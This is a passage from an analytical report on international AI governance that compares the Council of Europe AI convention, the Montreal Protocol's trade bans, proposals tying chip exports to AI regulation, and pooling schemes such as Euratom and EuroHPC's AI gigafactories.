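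Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven non-member states that joined the negotiations can sign at any time. Any other state can join only once the treaty is in force, and it needs an invitation, which requires the parties' unanimous consent. A single party could therefore keep out China, which took no part in the talks. This makes the convention less open than Hoxtell's description of it as "universally open to accession" suggests.

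Parties have strong protection against new obligations because an amendment takes effect only when all of them have accepted it. They can also leave on about three months' notice. The treaty imposes no trade restrictions on states outside it. Article 25 encourages parties to help those states act consistently with the treaty and join it.

### One product under two declarations

Suppose the treaty is in force, and Norway and Ukraine have both ratified it and kept their declarations. A company sells the same software for ranking job applicants to a supermarket chain in Oslo and another in Kyiv. In each city the software rejects a qualified woman, and she suspects discrimination.

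Norway has promised to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, so it must require risk assessments of such software and, where appropriate, testing before use. If the software can significantly affect the rights of the applicant in Oslo, she should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to a competent authority.

Ukraine must also address the risk of discrimination, but it may choose how. It could rely on its existing discrimination law and a voluntary code for software companies. The applicant in Kyiv could still sue under Ukrainian law, and Ukraine would still have to protect her rights under the human rights treaties it has joined. But the AI convention would not guarantee her the information she needs to prove her case.

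If the buyers were public employment offices, both women would have the same protection, because the convention's full obligations cover public authorities in every country that joins. Neither country would have to apply it to intelligence services screening recruits for national security work.

Norway and Ukraine may differ less in practice. Norway can meet many of the obligations with existing laws, and Ukraine may adopt strict rules for companies without committing to them under this treaty. Each must report to the other parties on what it does about companies, even if it does very little.

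### Was the concession worth making?

Critics argue that the clause leaves out the companies that matter most. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, warned during the negotiations of "a blank check for Big Tech". The EU's data protection supervisor called the draft a missed opportunity. Karine Caunes of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said in a statement from the center that the text did not fully reach the systems with the greatest impact, those that private companies deploy.

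The complaint is fair, but the clause does less damage than it may seem to. A government can regulate any company that sells in its territory, wherever the company builds its systems. An American developer that sells in the EU, for example, must obey the AI Act whether or not the United States ratifies the convention. The clause matters most for people in states that choose other measures, especially outside Europe, because Council of Europe members already have duties under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from some abuses by private companies.

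Defenders of the clause reply that the largest AI producers would have stayed away without it. The Loop argues similarly that the United States might have withdrawn from the talks. The threats of January 2024 support this argument, although governments sometimes sign treaties they have threatened to reject. All five states that made those threats signed once they had the clause, three of them on the first day.

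By 23 October 2026, however, none of the five had ratified the treaty or declared how it would treat its companies. A signature only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The Global Governance Institute warned in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* in 2024 that the concession did little to make ratification by the US Senate more likely. Hoxtell thinks ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump, who has rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

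The record is less damning for the other four, because ratification is often slow. Norway has not ratified either, although it accepted the full obligations on the day it signed. The United States took almost five years to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime. The AI treaty's flexibility may also attract smaller states. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to national law, according to the news site Meta.mk.

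So far, the concession has won signatures from large AI producers but has not bound any of them. It will also be hard to reverse, even if the United States never ratifies, because every party would have to accept an amendment removing the clause, including any that have relied on it to spare their own companies.

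## The Montreal Protocol and the proposal to tie chip imports to membership

States lose very little by staying outside the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, puts much more pressure on states to join. Membership is open to any state, but the parties refuse to trade in the controlled chemicals with states that stay out. Every member of the United Nations has now joined. Two proposals would apply similar pressure for AI by making a country's access to advanced chips depend on how it regulates AI.

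### What the 1987 treaty required

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In the 1980s, refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams commonly contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country that gave them up alone would pay the full cost of replacing them and share the benefit with everyone else.

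The first limits were modest. The original text, in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required each party to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so the limit also applied to countries that made no CFCs. The treaty allowed no reservations. A party could leave on a year's notice, but only after four years.

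These limits bound no government until at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified the treaty. Enough states ratified it in time for it to enter into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed. A similar clause in an AI treaty, requiring ratification by states with two-thirds of the world's compute, would let the United States block the treaty by not ratifying it.

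The restrictions on trade with outsiders came in stages. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from states outside the treaty. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to those states when calculating its own consumption, so every tonne it sold them used up part of its domestic allowance. Later amendments added an export ban. The parties also agreed to list products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing them from outsiders.

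The protocol's parties considered extending the import ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but not on a circuit board from which they evaporated months earlier.

A state could avoid the trade bans without joining if it submitted data on its chemicals and a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits. The bans therefore penalized unrestricted use of the chemicals, which made them easier to defend than a penalty for refusing to sign.

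### Time and money for developing countries

A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. The delay did not satisfy the largest developing countries. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted joining, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

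In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund through which richer members would pay developing members' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. As amended, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) acknowledges that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon" this money and technology transfers. If a developing country notifies the other parties that it cannot comply because the help has been inadequate, they cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem.

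### Amendments that need consent and adjustments that do not

The parties can tighten the treaty by adjustment or by amendment, and they did both at a meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. An adjustment changes the limits on a chemical that the treaty already controls, and it binds every party without further ratification. The Copenhagen adjustment brought forward the end of CFC consumption in industrial countries from 2000 to 1996 and became binding the following September. The parties also added new chemicals, including some that industry was using to replace CFCs. That required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

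An adjustment pools sovereignty because it can bind a party that voted against it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. Under the 1987 rules, if they failed, two-thirds of those voting could adopt an adjustment, provided that they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. That gave heavy users a lot of influence. The current rule requires two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose an adjustment on the other. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus.

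Amendments are opt-in, but a state that declines one may face the treaty's trade bans on the chemicals concerned. Under the treaty, it is a non-party for those chemicals, even though it remains a party for everything else. For hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases added by the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the bans start only in 2033.

### Why most states would otherwise stay out

The economist Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) uses a simple model to explain why states stay out of treaties that would benefit them all. Suppose there are 20 identical states. Each pays 10 to comply with a treaty, and each state that complies gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state acting alone would lose 7 by complying. If all 20 complied, each would receive 60 and pay 10, for a net gain of 50.

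Barrett assumes that members act as a group and comply only if they are better off than if none of them complied. The table shows the payoffs when groups of different sizes comply. The last column shows what one member would get if it left and the remaining members then reconsidered whether to comply.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
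| 3 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 20 | 50 | No outsiders | 57 |

With three members, each would lose by complying, so none would comply. With four, each would gain 2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop complying and everyone would get nothing, so all four have a reason to stay. With five, one member can leave knowing that the other four will keep complying. It saves its cost of 10 and loses only the benefit of 3 from its own compliance.

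The stable group therefore has four members. A fifth state's net benefit would fall from 12 to 5 if it joined, so the other 16 states stay out. Together, the 20 states get 200, compared with 1,000 if all of them joined.

Now suppose the members can impose a penalty of 8 on each outsider. A state facing a group of four gets 4 if it stays out and 5 if it joins, so it joins. Joining always lowers a state's payoff by 7 before any penalty, so any penalty above 7 leads each remaining state to join in turn until all 20 are members. There is then no outsider left to penalize.

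In trade disputes, a threat can work without being carried out. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and kept them after the World Trade Organization ruled against it. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. Barrett (2008) recounts in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

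Without a penalty, large treaties can achieve little in the model. Suppose there are 200 states and compliance costs 598 instead of 10. All 200 would join, because if one left, the other 199 would lose by complying and the treaty would collapse. But each member would gain only 2. Barrett's general result is that a treaty that relies solely on its members' threat to stop complying can attract nearly every country only when the total gains are small.

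### What the model leaves out

Barrett models states as identical, though he admits that real ones are not. Their differences matter a good deal for compute, because the United States and China have most of it. Many other states would give up almost nothing by complying with a limit on the largest training runs, so getting them to join would be easier than in his model, but their compliance would do little to reduce the danger.

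The model also assumes that each additional member adds the same benefit. That is roughly right for CFCs, because the damage a country does is proportional to how much it emits. The assumption may be wrong for an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single country that allowed the system to be released unsafely could undo much of what the others had achieved.

Barrett argues that a penalty large enough to keep states in a treaty can also make them obey it, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left. But this works only if the other members detect the cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising again, years after its production was supposed to have ended, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because the gas was in the atmosphere, where a secret AI training run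 would leave no comparable trace.

The simple penalty of 8 also stays the same however many states have joined, whereas a trade ban hurts outsiders more as membership grows. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) describe a later model of Barrett's that includes this effect. In that model, members and outsiders lose their trade with each other, which creates a tipping point.

For example, suppose each of the same 20 states loses 1 for every state it can no longer trade with. If there are 10 members, an outsider loses 10 by staying out. It would lose 16 by joining, 7 from compliance and 9 from the end of its trade with the remaining outsiders, so it stays out. If there are 13 members, it loses 13 either way. With more than 13 members, every outsider does better by joining.

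A treaty with a trade ban therefore needs a large group at the start. The Montreal Protocol had a threshold of two-thirds of world consumption, so most of the market was already inside the treaty when the ban began. Inside Climate News describes how the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until the rest had almost no choice but to join. The OECD counted 163 ratifications by 1997 and described the treaty's use of trade restrictions as novel.

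It is harder to say how much the restrictions contributed. The fund arrived at about the same time, and chemical companies had their own reason to support the treaty, which promised a growing market for their substitutes. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in these cuts. They suggest that the treaty may have been more symbolic than truly cooperative.

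Their result is a reason not to credit the treaty with every early cut. But it covers a period before the import ban took effect and before the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs, so it provides little evidence on whether the ban helped bring in reluctant states in the 1990s.

### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would bar non-member states from buying advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that could develop separately and later support one another.

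| Institution | What it would do | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation of frontier AI | Make companies report very large training runs in advance, secure their models and submit to safety tests, with official approval perhaps required later | Licensing in other high-risk industries |
| International AI Agency | Agree common safeguards, check compliance and spread the benefits of AI | International Atomic Energy Agency |
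| Secure Chips Agreement | Stop exports of advanced chips in large quantities to states that the agency has not found compliant | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Allied public-private partnership | Pool money and chips from the United States, its allies and companies to train frontier models | The programme that built the F-35 fighter |

National regulation would come first, because the agency would have nothing to check without it. Belfield starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would rise over time so that the rules covered only a few companies. The agency would grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. At first it would compare companies' published policies with what they had promised. It might also inspect data centres, but only much later.

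Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would withhold chips from states that did not take part in the agency, but only in the last phase. A state that later complied could have its access restored. In the first phase, chip companies would report sales to a common registry. Belfield thinks the registry could begin with reports from just six firms: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Governments would then make each holder responsible for the chips in its possession and audit some of them at random. Later chips might include features that reveal their location or stop them working without authorisation.

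Belfield gives two reasons to think that this would hurt. Chips go out of date so quickly that a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. They are also hard to buy elsewhere. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement would need only a small group of active members to begin.

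The last institution is a joint project to build frontier AI, which Belfield compares with projects run by one company or one government. He ranks the joint project first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy. It ranks second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. The feasibility ranking is the easiest to believe, since the project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and its members would have to share control. The other three institutions do not depend on this project.

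### Certifying countries instead of companies

A year earlier, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries based on whether their own regulators applied agreed minimum standards to civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The organization would not license companies or inspect individual AI projects as a matter of course.

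Participating countries could refuse to export chips and other inputs to countries without a certificate, and refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some notice, a country should have to write these bans into law to be certified. Governments normally struggle to organise a joint penalty because each hopes the others will bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that declined to enforce the bans would risk losing its own certificate, so states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing them.

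The chip ban would probably be easier to apply than the import ban, because a chip is a physical object with a manufacturer and a buyer, while a car designed with the help of an uncertified AI system looks like any other car. Barrett sees the same difficulty in taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, because identical products can have very different emissions. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up on restricting imports of goods made with CFCs for much the same reason. An import ban might still work for AI services sold under their developer's name.

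National regulators would deal with the companies, which should reassure governments that fear losing industrial secrets to foreign inspectors, but the organisation would learn less about what any one company was doing. Belfield's agency would deal more directly with the companies and might eventually enter their data centres, though he regards the two designs as points on a spectrum.

### What aviation audits and financial lists have achieved

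Trager and colleagues base their model partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The audits themselves carry little penalty, but they matter because countries with valuable routes can restrict airlines from a country with a weak regulator.

Early in 2015, ICAO notified Thailand of a serious safety concern about how it supervised its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. In June, after Thailand missed the deadline to resolve the concern, ICAO publicly red-flagged the country. The United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025. An audit backed by market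 access changed how a government regulated, but other governments decided for themselves how long the penalty lasted.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, goes further by publishing two lists of countries with weak controls. Banks treat customers from those countries as riskier, so a listing can be costly even without government sanctions. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the milder "grey list" reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. While on that list from 2018 to 2022, Pakistan tightened its laws and convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism.

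The lists have changed countries' laws more than their practices. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still implemented them poorly. North Korea and Iran have remained on the stricter list for years, perhaps because a state already cut off from most foreign banks has little more to lose. An AI certificate could fail in the same two ways. A government might pass the required law but give its regulator no staff, and a state already barred from buying advanced chips would have less reason to seek a certificate.

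Belfield points out that neither ICAO nor the FATF is backed by a treaty restricting the supply of a dangerous material, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Trager and colleagues' optional chip ban would partly make up for the lack of such a treaty.

### Would the suppliers agree?

Both proposals depend on a few governments blocking sales that their companies want to make. Parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up sales of cheap chemicals they already planned to replace, but chip suppliers would give up sales of one of the most valuable products in the world. Each would also worry that another might take the business. Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility, because a threat deters nobody if carrying it out would do too much harm to the countries making it.

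Belfield replies that the suppliers have already begun restricting chip exports. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and other suppliers later adopted related controls, partly because they shared American concerns about China and partly because they depend on the alliance. These motives explain why suppliers would deny chips to a rival, but not why Washington would deny them to a friendly government whose AI law was inadequate.

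Belfield has a different argument for that case. Once supplier states regulate their own companies, they will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by offering weak rules. This is plausible, but it works only if the suppliers have strict rules to protect. When Belfield was writing, President Biden's executive order still required American developers to report very large training runs. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this requirement lapsed with the order in January 2025. The United States, as the largest supplier, would now have to decide on its own standard before asking other countries to meet one.

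Delay also weakens the penalty. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years if not decades from an independent supply of advanced chips. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers can enforce rules through hardware is getting shorter. Meters built into chips to count their operations might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful. A simple export ban does not need such meters, but an agency that wanted to check how a country used the chips it had bought might find that the country could buy them elsewhere by the time the meters were ready.

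### Is it coercion?

A country with no advanced chips may see either scheme as an order from the countries that have them. Belfield acknowledges that critics could say his agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly allows only some states to have a dangerous capability. He also expects large chip buyers without a suitable regulator, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent it. China might see the agreement as another hostile act, and Belfield thinks China would probably not belong to the agency at first.

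His main answer is that critics should compare the agreement with existing export controls. Those controls deny China the most advanced chips whatever it does, while his agreement would let it regain access by accepting checks. He adds that the restrictions would cover, by his estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 chips, and that a country could still import small numbers of the restricted ones. The agency would also have a duty, copied from the nuclear agency's founding treaty, to spread the benefits of AI.

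The comparison with existing controls is persuasive in China's case, but less so for a country that can buy chips freely today and would face a new condition on importing them.

Trager and colleagues offer such countries more. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, which would spare them the cost of building a large regulator. Its board would include states without frontier AI companies, and the organisation or a separate body would share safe AI technology. Trager and colleagues also suggest that a small group might start the scheme and admit others later. That would make an early agreement easier, but the latecomers would have to accept standards they had no part in writing. The FATF already works somewhat like this. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

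The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar complaint by giving developing countries money, extra time and a majority vote of their own on adjustments. Neither AI proposal sets out a comparable fund or gives states without chips the power to block a tighter standard. Adding both would make the penalty look less like coercion, but the chip suppliers would have to pay for much of the fund and give up some control over the rules.

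## Euratom and EuroHPC: pooled nuclear fuel and pooled computers

Belfield's agreement would control who can buy advanced chips, but buyers would still own them. Some states have gone further and shared control of the scarce input itself. Members of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, have done this with nuclear fuel since 1958, and members of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking with supercomputers since 2018.

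### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious scheme of this kind was never carried out. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to the United Nations through its delegate, Bernard Baruch. The authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mining to plutonium production, and would license and inspect the rest. Any enrichment plant in national hands would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what a government meant to do with it.

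The Soviet Union had two main objections to the American plan. Baruch wanted to stop the great powers from vetoing Security Council punishment of violations, and the Soviet government, usually outnumbered at the UN, relied on that veto. It also objected to the order of the steps. Other states would accept international control first, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system worked. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks first.

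In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### What Euratom's members agreed to share

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Euratom as a smaller pool, among allies and for civilian use. Every EU member now belongs to it. Under the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), Euratom owns the members' civilian "special fissile materials", mainly enriched uranium and plutonium. But whoever properly holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's other rules, and gains or loses if its value changes. A Spanish utility that buys enriched uranium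 can therefore use it much as if it owned it.

This limited form of ownership came out of a dispute between France and West Germany. France wanted Euratom to own all fissile material and be its sole supplier, supposedly to guarantee equal access and effective controls. Deschamps argues in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* that France mainly wanted to prevent an independent German nuclear industry and secure cheap fuel for its own plants. West Germany wanted to promote its own industry. In February 1957 the six governments agreed that Euratom would own only the special materials, which left ore and natural uranium with their existing owners.

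The treaty also gives a common Supply Agency the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for nuclear material from inside or outside the Community. Its right of option lets it acquire ore and nuclear material produced in member states before the producer can sell them elsewhere. In a shortage, it must normally divide the supply on offer among buyers in proportion to their orders. Users may buy directly from abroad, initially for a year, if the Commission finds that the Agency cannot deliver in reasonable time or can do so only at an excessive price.

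Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission and have stronger rights than the IAEA's. They may at any time enter sites that handle the inspected material, see records and question staff, as far as their task requires. If anyone resists, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. The Commission can also penalise companies, at worst by taking away their nuclear material. Euratom's members must accept all of these powers, whereas states can choose which of the IAEA's layers to accept.

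Members can be outvoted on some subjects, but not on the central ones. A qualified majority of national ministers in the Council, normally 55% of states with 65% of the population, can set radiation safety standards and approve nuclear agreements with other countries. Fixing prices or changing the rules on supply, inspection or ownership requires unanimity, so any government can veto an extension of the pool.

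The pool also excludes weapons material. The Community does not inspect material that a member is specially processing for defence or has then placed in a military establishment, and it owns only material that is subject to inspection. France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, could therefore keep its weapons material outside both inspection and Community ownership. In 2005 the Court of Justice went further and ruled that the treaty does not apply to any military use of nuclear energy.

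### What they did in practice

Members began working around the supply rules before the treaty took effect. Fear of a uranium shortage had been one reason to create the Agency, but by 1956 many people expected a surplus, according to the European Parliament's working paper *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty* (2002). West Germany made its own supply agreements with the United States and Canada in late 1957, and France and Italy later made agreements with the United States. Cheap oil then made nuclear power much less urgent.

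The working paper found that the Agency had apparently never used its right of option or spent any of its capital. The key ownership provisions had never come into use either. France sometimes largely ignored the Agency, and unsuccessfully challenged the supply rules in court. The Council was supposed to confirm or replace those rules after seven years, but by 2002 it had done neither. The Parliament had its own grievance, since the treaty gives it little say over nuclear policy, but the evidence of unused powers is hard to dismiss on that ground.

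The Euratom Supply Agency's exclusive right to conclude contracts has become a power to approve them. According to its *Contract management*, the buyer and seller sign a contract and send it to the Agency within ten working days. The Agency then normally has another ten working days to sign it or give reasons for refusing. The European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)* lists a staff of 17, which can review contracts but would hardly be enough to run a fuel market.

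A power of approval can still affect trade. In the 1990s the Agency tried to limit imports of nuclear material from Russia, and the Court of Justice supported it in several cases. But pooling did not give members a new source of fuel. World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* reports that imports cover all of the EU's demand for fresh uranium, and about 16% of deliveries in 2025 were of Russian origin.

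By 2002 Euratom was devoting more than 70% of its inspection resources to two civilian reprocessing plants, at Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France. The European Parliament paper questioned the point of inspecting civilian plants in countries that also held weapons material that Euratom could not inspect. One reason for the inspections is that foreign suppliers want to know that fuel they sold for civilian use has stayed in civilian use. The paper suggests that giving the United States such a guarantee was one of the system's original purposes.

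Euratom's members accepted a strict common inspectorate, which helped them trade with outsiders, but did not let a common agency run their fuel market once they could easily buy fuel themselves. Chips are scarcer today than uranium was in the 1960s, so members of a compute pool would have more reason to use it. They might lose interest too if chips became plentiful.

### What Britain had to replace

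Euratom is legally separate from the European Union but shares its institutions and its exit clause, Article 50. The clause sets a two-year period for negotiations, which the members can extend. The United Kingdom joined Euratom in 1973 and gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave both bodies. It left on 31 January 2020, though most of the rules continued to apply until the end of that year.

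Britain first needed its own inspectors, so Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018 and the national nuclear regulator recruited staff to take over Euratom's work. The government also signed new safeguards agreements with the IAEA, because Euratom was a party to the old ones. It made new nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia and adapted an existing one with Japan, so that trade in fuel and equipment could continue.

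The withdrawal agreement also divided Euratom's property in Britain. Euratom's title to special fissile material passed to the companies and public bodies that had the right to use it, though Euratom kept some control over material held in Britain for users in the EU. Britain had to pay for the inspection equipment that Euratom left behind.

British reactors kept running throughout, but Britain had nearly four years to prepare and an experienced regulator to build on. A smaller member might have struggled. A state leaving a compute pool would face similar tasks if it had relied on the pool's auditors or bought its chips through the pool's contracts.

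### Who may join EuroHPC, and what they get

EuroHPC buys supercomputers and shares out time on them. Its members are the EU, more than 30 states and several industry associations. EU countries and countries associated with the EU's Horizon Europe research programme or its Digital Europe programme may apply to join. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) requires an applicant to accept EuroHPC's statutes in writing and explain how its own computing strategy fits EuroHPC's aims. The Governing Board, which represents the EU and the participating states, then assesses the application. Norway and Turkey are members, and Britain joined in 2024, four years after it left Euratom. A state can leave on six months' notice but must honour the commitments it has already made.

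The EU contributes up to €4.12 billion to EuroHPC, and the participating states must at least match what it spends, so the public budget is at least €8.2 billion if the EU spends its full share. Each state decides which machines it will help pay for, so EuroHPC combines pooled sovereignty with a good deal of opting in.

EuroHPC owns its largest machines and co-owns mid-sized ones with the states that helped buy them. Funders share computing time in proportion to what they paid. For example, EuroHPC paid half the cost of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and allocates half of its time. A group of countries paid the rest and divide the other half according to their contributions. Researchers in other countries can apply for EuroHPC's half, so a country that paid for no machine can still get some access.

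These machines are large for public research but small for AI. JUPITER, in Germany, has 24,000 GPUs, according to the Paris Peace Forum. If each is roughly equal to an H100, JUPITER has about one seven-hundredth of the world capacity that Stanford HAI estimated.

### The 2026 rules on AI gigafactories

An AI gigafactory is a data centre large enough to develop and run very large AI models. According to the regulation, the next frontier models are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as EuroHPC's most powerful "AI factories", its existing AI computing centres. EuroHPC's earlier rules did not provide an adequate way to fund facilities on this scale. The new rules took effect on 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026).

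Private money is meant to pay for most of each gigafactory. The EU covers up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must at least match it. A consortium, which will normally include companies, pays the rest and all the running costs. The EU and the states receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. For a gigafactory with €4 billion of computing infrastructure, the division could look like this:

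| Partner | Capital contribution | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €680 million | 17% |
| Participating states | €680 million | 17% |
| Consortium | €2.64 billion | 66% |

EuroHPC owns the EU-funded part of a supercomputer for at least five years. The EU can instead spend the same amount on guaranteed computing time, without owning any of the machine. Public bodies can use the EU's share free of charge, and so can small companies for their own innovation projects.

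Governments may pay only a third of a gigafactory's cost, but they keep control of some decisions. The Commission and the states that fund the facility sit on a public governance body, which must approve any change in the facility's ultimate ownership, any relocation of critical assets outside the EU and any significant change in the facility's strategic purpose. It must also approve any agreement on access for foreign entities that might raise security concerns.

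A gigafactory must be in an EU member state, and the legal entity that represents the consortium must be headquartered in the EU and under EU control. Companies from countries outside EuroHPC may join a consortium only if they satisfy security conditions, which are normally easier to meet if their government has signed a cooperation agreement. EuroHPC members outside the EU have no vote on which gigafactories to fund.

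The EU holds half the votes on the Governing Board. To select a gigafactory, the board needs the EU's support and that of at least 55% of the participating EU states, representing at least 65% of their combined population. When the board decides on matters concerning a gigafactory's public governance body, the states' half of the votes is divided according to how much each has committed to that facility, and a decision needs 75% of all votes.

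Suppose three states provide 60%, 30% and 10% of the national money for one gigafactory. The EU then has 50 votes and the states have 30, 15 and 5. The EU and the largest contributor together have 80 votes, enough to pass any decision. The EU and the two smaller contributors have only 70, too few to pass anything without the largest, so the smaller two can never change the result. Any state that provides more than half of the national money has the same power as the largest contributor here.

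EuroHPC allocates its own compute but does not regulate anyone else's. It cannot inspect a private data centre, limit a training run or stop a company from buying chips. Its conditions apply to a gigafactory consortium because it has signed a hosting agreement in return for public support. A developer that dislikes the conditions can build without EuroHPC's money. EuroHPC may negotiate framework contracts for advanced chips, but consortia can buy elsewhere, whereas Euratom members' fuel contracts need the Supply Agency's signature.

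### Could a compute pool reach the frontier?

The Paris Peace Forum blueprint of November 2025 argues that mid-sized economies could build frontier models by pooling compute. At present they can either depend on American or Chinese models, which the supplier might restrict or withdraw, or limit their use of AI and fall behind.

The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary on the OECD's website, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training a model and each run it themselves.

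The blueprint projects these costs for the most expensive single training run and the most expensive single computing cluster:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections assume that training costs keep growing 2.4 times a year and cluster costs 1.9 times, as they did in the past. Each figure covers a single project, not a year's budget, and a leading company may carry out several such projects a year. The training figures also exclude staff costs. The method has significant limitations, according to the blueprint, which compares these costs with more than €20 billion in EU commitments and five planned gigafactories, each with over 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. On these figures, a group of rich countries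 could afford to take part.

Spending on frontier AI in 2026 makes this look harder. The blueprint put American companies' spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion for 2025. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is roughly thirty times the EU's commitments. Much of that money pays for serving customers, so the total overstates the cost of developing a model.

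The size of the largest cluster is a better comparison. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres puts Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is enough for about 470,000 chips, nearly as many as in five gigafactories of 100,000 each. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $19 billion, close to the blueprint's projection for 2028. These rough estimates suggest that the largest clusters have grown faster than the blueprint projected.

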